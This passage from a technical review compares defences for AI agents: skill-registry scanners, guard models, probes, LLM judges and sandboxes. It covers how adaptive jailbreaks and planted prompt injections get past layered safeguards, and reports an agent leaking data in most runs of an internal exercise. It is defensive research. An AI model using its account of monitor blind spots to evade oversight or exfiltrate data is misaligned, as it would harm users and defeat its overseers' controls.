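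*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, more than half. Of these flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

ClawHub also gives each skill an overall verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it, not that it is abusive.

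| Flagged by | Clean (41,743 skills) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| VirusTotal | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| SkillSpector | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal finds malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector finds instructions that give an agent more power than the skill discloses. For example, one suspicious skill from a known OpenClaw developer controls a Roku streaming device. It does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without properly disclosing this or clearly limiting who can send them. An antivirus engine would find no malware in it. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry needs several layers, because a registry that relies on a single scanner will miss everything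 that scanner misses.

Independent evidence supports the idea that the scanners specialise. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested VirusTotal on 703 skills from ClawHub that two security researchers had confirmed as malicious. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those that deliver malware, but only 7% to 17% of those in the three other categories with enough cases to measure.

The overall verdicts are much weaker evidence. A language model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of them, and its input included the results of all three scanners. A scanner may therefore look accurate partly because its own results influenced the verdicts. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that SkillSpector, which also relies on a language model, may agree with the verdicts because the two models reason alike. They present their data as a measure of how often the scanners agree, not of which one is right.

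### Why the overlap is so low

Koc and colleagues measure the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number at least one flagged. The highest overlap for any pair was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector. But SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434, so their overlap would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did.

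SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged. The overlap is still low, mainly because SkillSpector flags nearly half the registry. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, almost three times the roughly 167 expected if they had flagged skills independently at their actual rates.

Scanners that flag different skills don't necessarily add much protection either. If the registry's verdicts are correct, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. Static analysis and SkillSpector flagged only six of the other 56.

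An earlier study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found even less overlap. It ran a rule-based scanner and LLM Guard, a library of learned and rule-based checks, on 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces. Between them, the tools flagged 12,847 skills, but both flagged only 128 of these (1.0%). Liu and colleagues concluded that the tools were "largely complementary rather than redundant" and gave this as their reason for examining every skill that either had flagged.

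Chance alone would have produced about 478 joint flags, and the tools produced fewer. This doesn't make them complementary, because two tools that raise false alarms on different skills also have a low overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed the 12,847 flagged skills and confirmed only 8,126 with enough confidence for Liu and colleagues to count them. Sanko and Tian found that scanners even flag some instructions that add oversight.

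Liu and colleagues also had researchers label 200 skills by hand. The rule-based patterns alone caught 91.2% of the vulnerable ones, so adding LLM Guard could have raised the catch rate by at most 8.8 percentage points, even if its flags were very different from those of the rules.

Agreement between scanners can be misleading too. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 skills were flagged by all five. The researchers then took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analyser had rated high-risk, and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

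That share is probably too low. A case stayed on the list only if the surrounding project looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in a project that looked harmless would have dropped off. But when two researchers inspected 18 of the projects, they judged all 18 harmless. Many of the flags the two scanners shared were probably false alarms.

### Shared flags and shared misses

In this invented example, a registry has 1,000 skills, of which 100 are harmful. Each scanner catches 50 harmful skills and wrongly flags 150 harmless ones. The two pairs of scanners differ only in which skills both scanners in the pair flag.

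| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful skills that both flag | 50 | 0 |
| Harmless skills that both flag | 0 | 50 |
| Skills that at least one flags | 350 | 350 |
| Overlap of flags | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful skills that both miss | 50 | 0 |

The individual scanners are equally accurate and both pairs have the same overlap, yet pair 1 misses half the harmful skills and pair 2 misses none.

If there are T harmful skills, of which one scanner catches a, the other catches b and both catch c, then

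joint misses = T − a − b + c

We can't determine c from the overlap of flags, because the overlap includes both harmful and harmless skills. We can't determine T from it either, because some harmful skills may have no flags. Measuring joint misses requires examining skills that no scanner flagged.

### Checking what nobody flagged

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares the results of static analysis, VirusTotal and an LLM-based scanner for skills on ClawHub. In June 2026, the three disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills for which all of them had returned a usable result.

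For the audit, Xiong and Zhang used 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. Of these, 122 had been flagged by at least one scanner and 154 by none. They drew 80 skills from the flagged group and 100 from the unflagged group. Two people labelled all 180 independently, without access to the scanners' results, then discussed the cases they disagreed on.

A skill deserved a flag if it raised a definite concern that a person should review. The skill didn't have to be malicious, but the ability to do something sensitive was not enough by itself. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills. In the table, sensitivity is 100% minus the miss rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

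| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 84.5% |

VirusTotal's low sensitivity is partly due to the standard, since a skill can need review without containing malware.

The most important result concerns the skills that no scanner had flagged. By weight, 24.16% of them deserved a flag, which is about 37 of the 154. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved one, so all three scanners missed about 35% of these. If their errors were independent, the joint miss rate would be

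38.9% × 78.3% × 74.9% = 22.8%

The same rates show what the other two scanners add to the LLM-based one under the any-block rule.

| | Missed (of about 107 that deserved a flag) | Wrongly flagged (of about 169 others) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-based scanner alone | 42 | 32 |
| All three scanners | 37 | 52 |

Static analysis and VirusTotal together caught about five of the 42 skills that the LLM-based scanner missed, and added about 20 false alarms. If the scanners' errors had been independent, they would have caught about 17 of the 42. Static analysis alone caught about 23 skills that deserved a flag and VirusTotal alone caught about 27, but the LLM-based scanner also caught nearly all of these.

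When static analysis or VirusTotal flagged a skill and the LLM-based scanner didn't, the flag was correct only about 18% of the time. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% should have been flagged. The difference may be due to chance, but a reviewer would apparently have found bad skills about as often by picking unflagged ones at random.

These numbers describe 276 skills that had not changed since March, so they can't be used to estimate how many harmful skills are on ClawHub. They also depend on how readily the two reviewers judged that a skill needed a second look. Even so, this is the most direct test of whether these scanners catch what the others miss, and they mostly didn't. As Xiong and Zhang point out, weak overlap between flags does not by itself support the claim that scanners are complementary.

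### Harm that no single part reveals

Scanners that inspect different parts of a skill may all miss the same harmful one, because the harm can lie in how the parts fit together. A script that uploads files is normal in a backup skill but suspicious in one described only as a spelling corrector. A scanner that reads only the script or only the instructions can't detect that mismatch.

*MalSkillBench* tested this by pairing scanners for software packages with detectors for prompt injection and running them on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Under the any-block rule, one pair caught 99.2% of the malicious skills but also flagged 96.4% of the harmless ones. Under the all-block rule, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

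The choice of tools partly explains the poor results. One scanner in the first pair, Microsoft's OSSGadget, flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless skills by itself, and adding a second detector under the any-block rule cannot reduce that number. A fairer test started with the best scanner in the study, the full version of Sentry's, which reads instructions and code together. Even with the most favourable choice of tools, adding one of each type under the any-block rule changed its F1 score only from 88.6 to 88.5.

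Scanners can also share a blind spot because none of them properly inspects one part of the package. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) ran five scanners on 36 skills with harmful material in such a part. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the skills, and most of the alerts were about content that was also in the clean versions.

### When adding a language model made things worse

In one test, adding a language model to a rule-based scanner made it miss more malicious skills and flag more harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) compares Cisco's scanner with and without its optional LLM analyser on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. It also tests the team's own pipeline, which applies static rules, runs each skill in a sandbox and has language models assess the evidence.

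| | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 7 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with LLM analyser | 12 | 40 |
| Pipeline that also ran the skills | 12 | 5 |

Under the any-block rule, adding a detector can't increase misses, so something else must have changed. Without the LLM analyser, Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert. With it, they used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, which can be "safe" despite several alerts. They describe a malicious skill that got through this way. The extra misses may therefore come from the new decision rule rather than the language model.

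The choice of model probably matters too. Truong-Le and colleagues used Qwen3 8B, a small model. *MalSkillBench* tested Cisco's scanner with and without GPT-5.4-mini. Adding the model reduced misses from 2,541 to 287 of 3,944 malicious skills, but raised false alarms from 384 to 1,465 of 4,000 harmless ones.

Even without a language model, the scanner's results vary widely between tests. It caught 91% of the malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test and 35.6% in *MalSkillBench*. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different benchmark that gave it only the main instruction file, it caught 6.4%. How much a second detector appears to add therefore depends heavily on which test a company uses for the first.

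Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline and Cisco's scanner with the LLM analyser each caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills (a recall of 0.85), but the pipeline raised five false alarms instead of 40. However, the model that made the pipeline's final decisions, Qwen3.5 122B, has about 15 times as many parameters as the one in Cisco's scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the larger model from that of the design.

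A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the pipeline's models the same and changing only the evidence they receive.

| Evidence | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the skill | 26 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 52 | 3 |
| Contents and record of the run | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Adding only the static findings doubled the number of malicious skills the models missed, perhaps because the models treated a lack of serious findings as a sign that a skill was safe. Adding the record of the run reduced both misses and false alarms. With that record, the static findings helped the models catch five more malicious skills without adding false alarms.

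Some of the benefit of running the skills may come from another model's judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 ran them, with instructions to skip anything unsafe and write down why, so the record contained its opinion of the skill as well as what the skill did.

*SkillSentry* (2026) also found that running skills reduces false alarms. On one benchmark, its system caught 96.1% of harmful skills and rarely flagged harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, when used with an LLM, caught 97.0% but flagged 53.7% of the harmless skills.

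Running a skill takes time, though. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed up to five minutes for each run, and the models then typically took almost two more minutes to assess the evidence. A registry can do this once for each new version of a skill, but few users would wait that long before every action an agent takes.

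## What changes when an attacker adapts

The skills in those scanner tests and the harmful actions in Yang's test of rules and judges did not change in response to the detectors. Fixed cases like these are suitable for testing detectors against over-eager agents and honest mistakes, which don't depend on knowing how the detectors work. But an attacker can study the detectors, try again after a failure and reuse whatever worked.

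Suppose a test contains several kinds of harmful action, and kind x makes up a share q(x) of the total. Let A(x) be 1 if the first detector misses that kind and 0 if it catches it, and define B(x) in the same way for the second detector. Then

joint miss rate = Σ q(x)A(x)B(x)

The error correlation φ also depends on q, the mix of attack actions. A real attacker can choose a different q from the one the test's designers chose. If both detectors miss one kind of action, an attacker who uses only that kind raises the joint miss rate to 100%, whatever the test showed.

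In Yang's data, seven of 560 harmful actions got past both the rules and Opus, about as many as would be expected if their misses were independent. An attacker who picked harmful actions from that test at random, and learned nothing between attempts, would have about a 72% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while one who already knew any of the seven would need only one attempt. Low correlation between the two checks' misses leaves fewer such actions to find, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker can reuse them.

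### Three questions about one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who ask whether layered defences fail independently are mixing up three questions. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to send a customer table to an outside server, and both a rule layer and a judge check the agent's actions.

1. Can the attacker cause the same harm past each defence when facing it alone? The attacker might leak the table past the rules with one command, and past the judge with a different one.
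2. Do both defences fail on the same input? To find out, a tester takes the command that got past the rules and gives it to the judge.
3. What gets past the assembled stack? Here the attacker faces the rules and the judge together, and needs one command that both allow.

An invented example shows why the first two answers don't determine the third. It has four versions of the command, A to D, and two possible stacks.

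| | Stack 1 | Stack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions the rules miss | A, B | A, B |
| Versions the judge misses | C, D | B, C |
| Versions both miss | None | B |

Suppose an attack on the rules alone finds version A, and an attack on the judge alone finds version C. In both stacks, the leak can get past each defence separately, but neither A nor C gets past both. These results are the same for the two stacks, even though stack 1 stops every version of the leak and stack 2 lets B through.

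The third answer doesn't settle the others either. If nothing gets past a stack of detectors, one detector may be stopping everything, and the rest could share every weakness without anyone noticing.

### Seven safeguards attacked separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to answer all three questions for chatbots, using two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. They put seven safeguards around each model:

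- a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable
- a simple statistic that looks for unusual fragments of text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, trained to recognise harmful requests and answers
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
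- a method that has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type, refusal or compliance

The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, and did this three times. They also attacked the unprotected model three times. An attack counted as successful if an automated grader judged the model's answer harmful.

On Vicuna, pairs of runs against the unprotected model succeeded on much the same requests (average φ of 0.62). They agreed because some requests are easier to get answered than others, not because two safeguards shared a weakness, since neither run used a safeguard. The grader caused little of the remaining disagreement. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had one set of answers graded twice, the two sets of grades had a φ of 0.93.

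For the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest value is only 0.026 above the 0.62 for two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, and the three estimates behind that 0.62 differ by as much as 0.094. So no pair clearly failed together more than two such runs did. The safeguards are plainly not independent, but the data don't show that any particular pair shares a serious weakness.

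Request difficulty explains most of the association. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for these 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment lowered φ by only 34% on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, so the 71% figure does not apply to all models.

The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. φ can't be high when two miss rates are far apart, so these low values don't show that the guard misses different attacks from the rest. The guard missed only 3% of the attacks and the improbable-text filter missed 72%, which limits φ to about 0.11, the value this pair had. The filter caught almost none of the attacks that got past the guard.

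The comparison with the unprotected model also needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs agreed at φ = 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher φ. A third run agreed with the first two at only 0.24 and 0.17, so the comparison was too unstable to support any conclusion.

### Strength against one attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the measurement on Vicuna with a second automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

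| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Improbable-text filter | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Unusual-text statistic | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Altered copies | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Refusal instruction | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The second attack made far fewer attempts than the first, so it should have done worse, and it did against six of the seven safeguards. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded 58 times in 300, compared with nine for the first attack. The difference in effort can't explain that increase.

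Anyone who had run only the first attack would have kept the guard and dropped the refusal instruction as useless. Under the second attack, the refusal instruction was the best safeguard of the seven, and the guard did barely better than no safeguard. (That may be unfair to the guard. The attacks on the safeguards built on what the attack on the unprotected model had already found, so they had a head start.)

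The improbable-text filter is a more extreme case. At the same threshold, it blocked all 100 prompts from an older, published attack, but none of the prompts from the first attack and none of the harmful requests in their plain form. If it were tested only on the older attack, the filter would look like a complete defence.

The middle probe on Vicuna showed a similar pattern. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests and ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC of 0.933, which would be respectable in most published tests. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first attack produced against it.

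Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and the correlation between two safeguards mean little unless the report also names the attack and the model under attack. They recommend treating diversity measured against a weak attacker as an upper bound.

The study provides little evidence about combining rules with learned detectors in particular. The unusual-text statistic is the closest of the seven to a hand-written rule. It blocked nothing in any of these three classes of prompt, so it couldn't catch anything another detector missed.

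### The same prompts for every safeguard

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 prompts from one full round of the first attack, 100 for each safeguard and 100 for the unprotected model. They then gave all 800 to every safeguard.

On Vicuna, neither the improbable-text filter nor the early probe blocked a single prompt. Their φ was exactly 1 because both left the model's answers unchanged, not because they share particular blind spots. The unusual-text statistic blocked seven prompts and the middle probe 30, while the guard model blocked 786. Four of the seven safeguards therefore did almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the unprotected model on the same prompts, because a safeguard isn't protecting anything if its results match the unprotected model's.

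That comparison also shows whether a detector's blocks made a difference. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the pattern of successes and failures still matched the unprotected model's almost perfectly (φ = 0.965). The unusual-text statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded. An organisation that reports how many attacks a detector blocks, without checking which would have worked, may be mostly counting attacks that were too weak to succeed.

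### The assembled stack

If nobody has attacked the whole stack, the obvious way to estimate what would get through is to count only the requests where the attack succeeded against each safeguard tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with an attack on the assembled stack. They did this with and without the guard model, because it blocked so much that it hid the effect of the other safeguards.

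| Vicuna, first attack | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Without the guard, attacks on the stack succeeded 10 percentage points more often than estimated from the separate tests. Six safeguards together stopped more attacks than the best one alone, but the gain was less than half the estimate. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards. The estimated attack success rates were 7 to 9 percentage points too low, and no pair stopped more attacks than its better safeguard did alone.

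They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Luck may explain a large part of it. The attack is partly random, so it sometimes fails on a request that it could have succeeded on, and the estimate treats a request as safe if even one of the separate attacks failed. The formula for joint misses shows how much this can matter. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 0.74 and with φ = 0.62 between them, would both succeed on

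0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of the requests. By this method, a "stack" of two safeguards that do nothing at all would seem to cut attacks from 74% to 67%. That is 7 points of imaginary protection, about the size of the gap for the real pairs. Whichever explanation is right, the estimate makes a stack look safer than it is.

Interactions between the safeguards clearly increased refusals of harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused in at least one test. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, but the full stack refused 398 (99.5%).

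Extra false alarms of this kind can't happen in a stack that blocks whenever any detector flags something, as long as the detectors don't change the text they check. But two of these seven safeguards change what the model reads or writes, and the others then check the altered text. Besanson found a similar problem with checks that correct an agent's orders.

The guard model alone let 3% of the attacks through and refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks to about 2%, a difference well within the margin of error, but raised the number of harmless prompts refused to 83. This comparison uses only the attack against which the guard did best, so it probably understates how much the other six help. Even so, few organisations would accept a system that refuses so many harmless requests.

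Llama 2 gave an even more lopsided result. None of the 300 attacks got past the full stack, but the stack also refused every one of the 500 harmless prompts. (The unprotected Llama 2 had already refused most of them.)

These were all attempts to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request in one message. The study did not test planted instructions, longer conversations or checks on tool calls, and its models are small and old. Its figures don't transfer to a stack that checks an agent's actions, but the reasons the three questions have different answers still apply.

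### Attacks designed for the stack

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, report that a staged attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time on a set of requests about catastrophic weapons, where conventional attacks on the same defences succeeded 0% of the time. They don't conclude that layers are useless, and they make several recommendations:

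- Don't reveal which component blocked a request. Every refusal should look the same and take the same time.
- Keep the models that act as filters strictly separate from models that are publicly available.
- Test the assembled system with attacks designed for several layers.

The first recommendation, hiding which component refused, would help because the 71% success rate assumes an attacker who can find this out. It would not solve the problem, since attacks still succeeded 33% of the time when the attacker had no direct access to the target system. McKenzie and colleagues built their own stack from fairly small open models, so a commercial system might do better. But they let their filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could tolerate.

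The first recommendation, a uniform refusal, fits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot's attacker receives the refusal, but someone who plants an instruction in a web page often never learns the results of the agent's detectors. A uniform refusal would also remove the explanations that help an agent find a safer approach after auto mode blocks an action.

The second recommendation is hard to follow for anyone who combines an open-source rule layer with a general-purpose judge, because an attacker can obtain both. A company could still keep its own rules and the judge's instructions private, but it shouldn't rely on them staying secret.

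Developers of agent defences increasingly accept that testing against fixed attacks is not enough. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents one such defence, warns that tests using a fixed set of attacks can substantially overestimate robustness. The US standards agency NIST advises that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, and that repeated attempts may give more realistic results than single ones.

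An adaptive test isn't necessarily a hard one, however. *APEX* (2026), which describes another defence for agents, tried an adaptive attack on AgentDojo with one model and found it little better than the original attacks. The paper left it out of its reported stress tests because surviving a weak attack would have been poor evidence that the defence works. Tests also need to include harmless work. In *APEX*, a competing guard let fewer attacks through when the attacks adapted, but largely because it rejected more of everything, and its users completed fewer legitimate tasks.

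### Auto mode's outside tests

Claude Code's auto mode has had more outside testing than most stacks. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test it in July 2026 with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had no access to beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result is good for the product, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. In addition, the attacks targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

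The same test is more informative about a competitor. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Codex's own automatic review was on. The review therefore stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. (OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.)

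Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts were repetitions of 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, the true success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as about 4%. For comparison, a public competition that NIST helped to analyse drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people against 13 models.

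Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. This doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, which was an average over scenarios aimed at a different model, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that would work against this model.

Apollo Research's tests were closer to what an adaptive attacker does, because Apollo was looking for weaknesses in auto mode itself. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports that the team inserted attacks into recorded sessions, ran existing benchmarks and tested the classifier dynamically. Anthropic's changes after the tests cut the classifier's misses from 12% to 7%.

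The 7% figure has two limitations. It combines attacks that Apollo had withheld with attacks that Anthropic had seen before it made the changes. The retest also used attacks collected against the old classifier, so it doesn't show how often the new one would fail if Apollo started looking for weaknesses again. Apollo expects to run such campaigns periodically, for instance when a new version of a detector comes out.

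Apollo also describes a trade-off in how much information to give a detector. Leaving out important details causes misses, but including too much gives an attacker more chances to plant text that influences the detector. The source of the information also matters, because software can look up whether a repository is public, while the text of a web page may come from the attacker.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents Tool-Guard, which protects agents against tools whose descriptions contain planted instructions. Neither of its two checks receives those descriptions, so an attacker can't use them to influence the checks. In one series of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, none succeeded, which the paper describes as the expected result. The drawback is that a check may need some of the excluded text to judge an action correctly.

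### Limits that need not recognise an attack

A defender can also reply that permission lists, FIDES and a sandbox that cuts an agent off from the network don't need to recognise an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a password that never enters the environment where the agent runs. The agent can't leak it, whether through a user's carelessness, the model's own mistake or an attack.

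In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving an agent harmful instructions, and the agent leaked data in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's detectors rely on what the user appears to want. Here the instructions came from the user, so there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection or denying the agent access to the data would have prevented the leak regardless of who gave the instructions.

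Limits also hold up better against repeated attempts. A network block with no gaps stops the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. By contrast, Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker doesn't need much skill for this, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time.

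Anthropic's documentation describes auto mode's classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and says that isolation still adds protection when an agent runs unattended. wunderwuzzi goes further, arguing that auto mode is no substitute for isolating the agent and monitoring it.

But limits have gaps too. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that data could leave its Cowork product through an address the product needs to function, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the flaw and now treats permission to contact an address as permission to do everything the address makes possible. The general-purpose sandboxing software in its products has held up well, but code that Anthropic wrote around it has failed. A company that builds its own limits should therefore expect some of them to have gaps.

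A limit may also cover less than its users assume. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and connections to external tools run outside it unless the user isolates the whole program. Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect what happened inside its virtual machine, and the activity logs that Anthropic offers instead don't provide live monitoring.

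As with Progent's permissions, no limit can remove an ability the agent needs for its work. A coding agent must be able to change the project's files, so it can also damage them. An attack that stays within the limits has to get past only the detectors.
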